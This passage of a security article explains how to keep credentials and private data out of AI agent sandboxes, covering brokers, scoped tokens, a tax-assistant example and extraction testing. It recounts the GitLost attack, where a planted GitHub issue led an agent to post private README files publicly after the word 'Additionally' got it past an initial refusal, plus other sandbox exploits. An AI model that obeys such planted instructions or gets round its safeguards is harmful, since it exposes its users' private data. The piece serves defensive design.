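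Removing a secret doesn't remove copies of it. Some installers save a password in a settings file for reuse, and a setup script could do the same by mistake. Codex keeps the state of a prepared container for up to 12 hours, and on business plans it shares that saved state among everyone who can use the environment. A colleague's agent, as well as the original developer's, could therefore read a password left in a file. Searching the container for the secret at the end of setup would catch simple mistakes.

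Setup secrets also don't help a program that needs a key after setup. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes a program that calls several language models whenever it runs, so Codex can't test it properly without the keys for those models. A broker would suit this case better than setup secrets.

The remaining option is to put a real credential in the sandbox but limit its permissions and lifetime. The first version of Claude Cowork kept the user's main login in the host computer's password store and gave the virtual machine a single-session token with fewer permissions. Anthropic could cancel that token without logging the user out. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* tells developers to give a token only the permissions its task requires, and says they can replace it during a session.

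| Approach | What code in the sandbox can read | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker at the network boundary | A placeholder, or nothing | Web services that take a key in each request | The agent can misuse any request the broker allows |
| Secrets during setup only | Nothing, if setup leaves no copy | Installing private software before the agent starts | Programs can't use the secret later |
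| Short-lived, narrow token | The token | Services that a broker can't handle | Anyone who copies the token can use it until it expires |

An operator can combine these methods, for example by installing private libraries during setup, using a broker for GitHub, and creating a one-hour database login that can read two tables. Creating short-lived tokens requires another credential, which must also stay outside the sandbox.

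### A month on 200 repositories, or an hour on one

To see how much each limit contributes, suppose a company has 200 private repositories, each with five changes a day. An attacker takes control of an agent at the start of a one-hour session. The credential is read-only, and the attacker can copy one repository a minute.

| What the agent has | Repositories the attacker can copy | Later changes the attacker can read |
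|---|---|---|
| A token in the sandbox for 200 repositories, valid for 30 days | 200, in 3 hours and 20 minutes | About 30,000 |
| A token in the sandbox for 200 repositories, valid for one hour | 60 | None after the hour |
| Brokered access to 200 repositories for one hour | 60 | None after the hour |
| Brokered access to one repository for one hour | 1 | None after the hour |

Multiplying repositories by hours gives 144,000 for the month-long token and 1 for the narrowest access. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because an attacker needs to copy each repository only once and after that mainly gains new changes. But the month-long token lets the attacker finish copying after the session has ended.

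The one-hour limit protects 140 repositories only because the attacker in this example is slow. At ten repositories a minute, the attacker would have all 200 in 20 minutes. Limiting the agent to one repository is more dependable because it works however fast the attacker is.

The broker makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to send every request through the sandbox and then get the data out, while a stolen token works from any computer. The operator also has a record of the requests and can end the session. The broker doesn't by itself change how many repositories the attacker can reach. If it gives access to only one, the attacker may gain almost nothing from using it, because the sandbox probably already contains a copy of that repository for the agent to work on.

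The token's scope would matter more if the token also allowed write access. An attacker could then add malicious code to 200 projects instead of one, and the company would have to check them all.

### The confused deputy

A broker can keep an agent from reading a credential but not from misusing it. The agent can request anything the broker's rules allow, and someone else may have told it what to request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program that has its own permissions and acts on requests from others, and it is confused when someone gets it to use those permissions for something they couldn't do themselves.

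Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after an incident with a compiler. The compiler was allowed to write to a folder that held a billing file. Users couldn't change that file themselves, but they could tell the compiler where to save some of its output. When a user gave the billing file's name, the compiler overwrote it. Nobody had stolen a password, and the operating system had correctly confirmed that the compiler could write there.

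A broker that holds an agent's credentials receives a request from a valid session to an approved site, but nothing in the request shows whether the user wanted it or a stranger's text caused it. For example, Check Point's attack through ChatGPT's package registry used ChatGPT's own Gmail connection to read the victim's email, so the attacker never needed the victim's login.

Hardy's remedy was to tie permission to the request, so that the compiler would use the user's authority to write its output and its own authority to write its records. The equivalent for an agent is to let it do only what the person it acts for could do. This is hard to apply because the text an agent reads can come from several people, and the model may combine all of it into one request.

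### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma Security published GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow Noma tested started when an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue and posted a public comment in reply. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

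Noma wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive and included instructions for the agent. Anyone could have posted it, since the repository was public. Once GitHub's automation assigned the issue, the agent read one README file from a private repository and another from a public one, then posted both in a public comment (SiliconANGLE, *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories*, 2026). The agent had refused at first, but adding the word "Additionally" to the instructions got past the safeguards.

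The agent was a confused deputy with permission to read private files and a way to publish them. The attacker therefore didn't need a token, and the agent didn't reveal one, so the attack could succeed even with all of GitHub's credential protections working. The checks on proposed changes would also have been little help, because the maintainers had allowed comments, one comment is well within any limit, and a README doesn't look like a password.

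The reports disagree about whether this was a flaw in GitHub's product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to the workflow's settings. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* stresses that there is no code fix, and that GitHub had not added the documentation note Noma proposed, which would warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. Both have a point. An organization, or at least Noma in its test, chose to give the agent such wide access, but it isn't obvious that letting an agent read private code for background also lets strangers read that code, and GitHub could have added a warning with very little effort.

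Giving the agent access only to the repository where the issue appeared would have prevented this leak, whatever text the issue contained. "No code fix" is therefore too pessimistic here, though it is true of prompt injection in general. GitHub had also written in March that it planned controls based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of the person who wrote the text. Such a rule would follow Hardy's remedy, because an agent answering a stranger's issue could read only what the stranger could read.

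Such a rule would make some agents less useful. A company might want its agent to read private code when answering public bug reports, since the cause of the bug may be there. The company could still have the agent draft an answer and post it only after an employee approves it. That is slower, and reviewers get careless, but someone who knows the company is more likely to recognize a private document than a program that searches for passwords is.

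Willison had described the same danger in May 2025, noting that GitHub's MCP server combined all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, advises companies to treat everything in a private repository that an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public". That is a fairly good description of the workflow Noma tested, but it goes too far for an agent that can't read issues from outsiders or send anything out.

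## Deciding what may be placed in a sandbox

Most of what goes into a sandbox is not a credential, so even with a broker, someone still has to decide whether to include each library, instruction file and document. Because the contents are assumed to be disclosed, the test for each item is whether it would be acceptable for the user to publish it.

Asking whether it would be acceptable for the user to publish an item is a stricter test than asking whether they may read it, and a more realistic one, because a user who has a copy can post it anywhere. The answer depends on the user. A tax return is fine in its owner's sandbox, but putting it in a stranger's is a serious breach. If several people can instruct the assistant, the item has to pass the test for each of them.

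### Five classes of contents

| Class | Examples | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | Python, public software libraries | Include |
| Acceptable to reveal | Instructions the company has approved for release | Include |
| Belonging to this user | The user's uploads and results | Include for as long as the task needs them |
| Belonging to someone else | Another customer's documents, a publisher's book, the company's trade secrets | Leave out, or keep behind a service |
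| Conferring authority | Passwords, keys, tokens | Leave out, and use a broker |

"Someone else" includes the company that runs the assistant. The company can decide that one of its files is acceptable to reveal, but a person with the authority to release the file should decide this before launch, as Google's security team did for Gemini's Python code.

A file with mixed contents belongs in the strictest class that applies to any part of it. For example, an instruction file that contains a key belongs with the files that confer authority, even if its other 300 lines describe how to format a table. The developer can usually avoid this by splitting the file.

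An item that passes the test may still need protection from outsiders. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The equivalent for a sandbox is to repeat the test whenever the assistant opens a stranger's document, asking whether the stranger could acceptably publish the sandbox's contents. The user's tax return would fail, so the operator should open the stranger's document in a separate sandbox or close every route by which data could leave.

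### Guidance from standards bodies and governments

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, takes a similar position on system prompts. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat a prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep credentials and permission structures in systems the model can't directly access. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the category now covers all hidden context, including developer instructions and tool descriptions, and developers should assume that people can discover it.

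SecureFlag's training page *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* advises developers to assume that users could obtain any context the model has, which is very close to the disclosure assumption. The same reasoning applies to files in a sandbox because, although a file may never enter the model's context, one command can print it there.

Government agencies are more cautious about agents in general. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends never giving agents broad access to sensitive data. It also recommends replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job ends. Both recommendations fit the test well. But the agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is much stricter than current practice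 and would rule out an assistant that handles tax returns, however carefully the company prepared its sandbox.

NIST, the American standards agency, offers less on agents so far. It is planning sets of security controls for several kinds of AI system, including single agents and groups of agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a NIST project page last updated in October 2026, still lists the agent versions as proposals. The only draft controls on the page are an annotated outline for predictive AI.

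### A tax assistant with eight items

Suppose a company offers a tax assistant. A client uploads pay records, the assistant fills in a return, and the company charges a fee that depends on how complicated the return is. The developers want to put eight items in the sandbox.

| Item | Class | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Software libraries | Already public | Include |
| Instruction file for completing forms | Acceptable to reveal | Include after review |
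| Pricing formula | Belonging to someone else (the company) | Move behind a service |
| Licensed tax handbook | Belonging to someone else (the publisher) | Move behind a search service, if the license allows it |
| The client's own return | Belonging to this user | Include for the session |
| Another client's return | Belonging to someone else | Leave out |
| Database key | Conferring authority | Leave out, and have a service fetch the records |
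| Log file | Depends on what it records | Leave out, and keep the log elsewhere |

The libraries are easy to approve, but their versions matter. Pluto Security advises developers to pin the version of each package, because a sandbox that installs the latest release could pick up a malicious one. Here, the malicious code would run in the same sandbox that holds the client's return.

Whoever reviews the instruction file should look for rules that work only if the client doesn't know them. OWASP's example is a banking chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Knowing the limit helps an attacker get past it only if the bank relies on the model to enforce it. The tax company's file might include a rule to refer a return to an accountant if deductions exceed 30 percent of income. The company should run that check on its own server when the client submits the return. A client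 who knows the rule could still claim 29 percent, but couldn't avoid the check by persuading the assistant to skip it.

The client's tax return has to be in the sandbox because the assistant works on it. It may also name a spouse and children, but the client already has that information. The main dangers are that outsiders could get the data and that copies could remain after the session. The sandbox should therefore have no internet access, hold only the tax years the task needs, and be deleted when the session ends.

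Another client's tax return could easily end up in the sandbox by accident, for instance if a developer used it as a sample of a well-completed form. Deleting the client's name may not make the return anonymous, since an unusual combination of incomes can identify someone. An invented return would work just as well as the sample.

The developers wanted the database key in the sandbox so that the assistant could look up last year's return. A service outside the sandbox can hold the key and fetch the return instead. It should take the client's identity from the login and refuse any client number the model supplies, so that planted instructions can't be used to get another client's record. Moving the key to an environment variable would not help, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs' *How to know if container environment variables can be trusted* forbids storing secrets there.

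A log of errors from the client's own session is harmless, but one that arrives with the image may contain other clients' names or whole requests, including tokens. Code in the sandbox could also falsify a log stored there. Park showed that a background program in ChatGPT's sandbox could watch for a user's documents and replace the links in them, and a log is no harder to change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend running agents where they can't write to logs. Because the harness handles every command, it can keep the log outside the sandbox.

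### Services outside the sandbox

A service can keep the pricing formula on the company's own server and return only a fee. This protects the formula only if no one can work it out from the fees.

Suppose the fee is $60, plus $25 for each employer, $90 for each rental property, and 0.5 percent of business income. If the service gives quotes for hypothetical returns, a client needs only four:

| Hypothetical return | Quote | What the client learns |
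|---|---|---|
| No income | $60 | The basic fee |
| One employer | $85 | $25 per employer |
| One rental property | $150 | $90 per property |
| $10,000 of business income | $110 | 0.5 percent of business income |

The client has to guess that the fee is the sum of its parts, but a few more quotes would confirm it. The company could give only one quote per finished return, so that each client learned a single number, but clients could still compare fees or open new accounts with invented returns. A formula with hundreds of interacting factors would take far more quotes to recover. This one only adds up a price for each part, so the company might as well publish it as a price list.

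The handbook raises the same problem on a larger scale. If it has 300,000 words and the search service returns up to 150 words per search, copying it takes at least 2,000 searches. At 20 searches a day per account, that is 100 days for one account or ten days for ten accounts. A yearly cap of 200 passages per client would limit one account to a tenth of the book, but the service can't easily tell ten cooperating clients from ten ordinary ones.

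Rate limits still give the company time to notice an attack. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed requests may be an early warning. The service must also send only the passages. OpenAI's file search for custom GPTs ran outside the sandbox and still leaked, because it sent whole documents to the browser.

Statistics can reveal another client's data even if the service never returns an individual record. Suppose the assistant tells freelance photographers the average deduction among the company's other photographers. Ten clients average $4,000. After an eleventh joins, the average is $4,500. The total has risen from $40,000 to $49,500, so the new client deducted $9,500. Requiring at least ten people in each group doesn't prevent this, because both groups meet the requirement. If the company instead published a table once a year, people would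 have far fewer chances to subtract one total from another.

OWASP warns of a related risk in search systems that hold several customers' documents. According to SC Media, attackers may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even when login checks work.

Designers should therefore apply the publication test to all the answers a user could collect, including through a few extra accounts. Some leakage may be acceptable. OWASP points out that users can work out many of a prompt's rules by watching how the assistant behaves. Changing which server holds the rules does not prevent this.

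### Checking the finished image

Google's reviewers checked what they expected Gemini's sandbox to hold, but an automated build step had added more. A company should therefore check the finished image as well as the list of planned contents. It should also check a running sandbox, because environment variables, mounted folders and internal services may appear only at startup.

The simplest check is a file inventory. A program running as root lists every file, variable and process, and the company compares the result with its approved list. An image can hold tens of thousands of files, but most come from public packages. The program can match those against the packages' published checksums, so people review only the rest. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a software bill of materials, a list of a system's software components. That helps with libraries, but it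 wouldn't normally include a client's return that someone left in a temporary folder.

Secret scanners search for text that looks like a key or password. Such secrets are common in container images. HashiCorp's *How to close attack vectors for exposed secrets in Docker* reports that Cybernews found more than 48,000 secrets in 5,500 of 10,000 public images, although some were harmless. Colman's *Container security threat vectors* notes that NIST's container guide, by Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone (2017), included embedded plain-text secrets among the risks of images. Trend Micro's *Mining Through Mountains of Information and Risk* describes .env configuration files as perhaps the most sensitive type of file it found in exposed image stores.

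A scan should also cover the image's history. An image consists of layers, each recording changes to the layers below. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on machine credentials, warns that if a developer adds a password in one layer and deletes it in the next, the earlier layer still contains it. Code in a running container can normally read only the combined result, so the assistant's user couldn't print that password, but anyone who could download the image could recover it.

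Scanners detect keys by their format, so they miss pricing formulas and client names. The company can add its own searches for these, for example by listing the clients whose records its developers use for testing.

Compiled programs need a separate inspection. Gemini's confidential definitions were inside one large program, which a file inventory would list as a single line. A reviewer can extract the readable text from a program, unpack any archives inside it, and examine the build system's record of what went into it. VMware sells a scanner that looks for secrets in executable files. Compiling the pricing formula would not protect it, because a client could run the program on any number of invented returns or use standard tools to recover the calculation.

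Marker files help detect copying. Each contains a random string that appears nowhere else, so the company can search for it in outgoing text or on public websites. A simple search will miss an encoded copy, as it would have with Gemini's detection string. A marker in the ordinary part of the sandbox also proves little, since users are allowed to copy those files. Markers are more useful in places the user should never reach, such as an invented client's record in the database. If that record's string turns up in a real client's session, the session has reached data it shouldn't have. If each version of the image has its own string, the company can also tell which version a published archive came from.

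The last check before release is an extraction test. A tester with an ordinary account tries to extract everything they can, including files, variables, process memory and replies from internal services. The tester should run code directly in the sandbox as well as asking the model, because a model that refuses in one conversation might comply in the next. The assistant passes if everything the tester obtained is on the approved list, even if the model handed it over on request. Finding a file that shouldn't be there means the assistant fails, even if the model refused to hand it over.

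Pluto Security ran similar tests on Anthropic's hosted agents in April 2026, and every attempt to bypass the network controls failed. A company should repeat its own test whenever the image changes and automate as much of it as possible.

### Proprietary instructions

Sources disagree about how much protection an assistant's instructions deserve. F5's *Module 7*, a training exercise from a company that sells security products, compares leaking a system prompt to disclosing a proprietary application's source code. OWASP considers the disclosure itself a minor risk. They are partly talking about different harms, since well-tested instructions may be very useful to a competitor even if they give an attacker no access.

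A developer can accept exposure, as Anthropic did when it published Claude's document skills. The developer loses least if the instructions describe good general practice, which a competitor could work out anyway. Accepting exposure also saves the effort of hiding them.

Another option is to leave the file in the sandbox and rely on a license and copyright. The threat of a lawsuit may stop an established competitor from copying the text into its own product, but anyone can still read it. Copyright generally protects the wording and not the method, so a competitor could write new instructions that do the same thing. A license binds the people who agreed to it, which may not include someone who finds a copy on a public website. The company would also have difficulty claiming the file as a trade secret, because the law usually requires reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and every user can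 read it.

The company can also move the logic to its own server. This works well for calculations, such as the fee, and for checks that a conventional program can do. It is harder for advice on how to interpret a messy pay record, because a model has to read that advice to use it. A second model could read it on the server and return only the result, but the company would then pay for two models, and clients could still infer some of the rules from the results.

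For the tax assistant, it seems best to accept that the form-filling instructions can be read, and to add a license notice, which takes little effort. The F5 comparison fairly shows how much instructions can be worth. But companies that value their source code usually keep it on their servers, and instructions worth that much should be kept there too.

### Responding to a public report

If someone posts an archive online and describes it as the tax assistant's leaked internal files, the company should first search it for credentials. It should immediately revoke any it recognizes and investigate afterwards. When a widely distributed image contains a secret, NHIMG advises assuming that copies are still live until the company has revoked the secret and cleaned up its image stores.

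The company should next check whether the files are real, since models sometimes invent them. It can compare the files' checksums with those in the image, look for its marker string, and read the harness's record of the session. It should preserve that record. According to Pluto Security, archiving a session on Anthropic's hosted agents keeps its event log, while deleting the session destroys it. The log may contain a client's tax data, so it needs restricted access and its own deletion date.

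The five classes give a rough guide to severity. SecureFlag rates exposed context from informational, if it holds nothing sensitive, to critical, if it includes credentials. The middle rows below are one reasonable way to fill in the levels between.

| What the archive contains | Severity | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Public software or approved instructions | Informational | Confirm publicly that users may read these files |
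| The reporter's own documents | Usually informational | Check that nobody else obtained them |
| Company files that nobody approved | Low to high, depending on the contents | Remove them and fix the build step that added them |
| Another client's data | High | Find the source, stop the leak and tell the client |
| A working credential | Critical | Revoke it, then check whether anyone used it |

How the files got out can raise the severity. A public library has no value in itself, but if it was copied from the host machine, someone got past the isolation. Leaking a client's return is worse if it was stored in the image than if it came from a misdirected session, because every user of that image could have read it. The company should also check earlier versions of the image, since the first person to report a file may not have been the first to find it.

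If every file was on the approved list, the company can tell the reporter so and leave the sandbox unchanged. Instructing the model not to list files would make the report harder to reproduce without making anything safer. If a file was not on the list, the company should remove it and rerun the extraction test, because the same mistake may have let in others. Removing the file doesn't affect copies people already have, so a client whose return was in the archive needs to know which details it contained.
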